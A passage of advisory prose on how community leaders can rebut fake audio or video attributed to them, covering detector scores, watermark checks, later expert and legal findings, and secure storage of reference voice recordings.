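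An automatic detector can help on the first day if the leader treats its result with caution. A high score from a tool with a low false-alarm rate supports a denial. A low score means little, and if the leader bases his denial on one tool, his opponents have a reason to run the clip through another. A search for a watermark is just as quick, but it helps only if the search finds one.

Expert analysis, account bans, arrests and court findings mostly come later. They can stop the same clip from causing trouble if it recirculates, as the Sadiq Khan recording did on TikTok, and can clear a leader's name with people who did not believe him at first. Some preparation makes them faster. A council of clerics or chiefs could leave good recordings of its members' voices with someone both sides trust, so that experts can compare them with a suspect clip. These recordings need careful storage, since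 a forger could use them too. The council could also agree on one place to publish all genuine statements.
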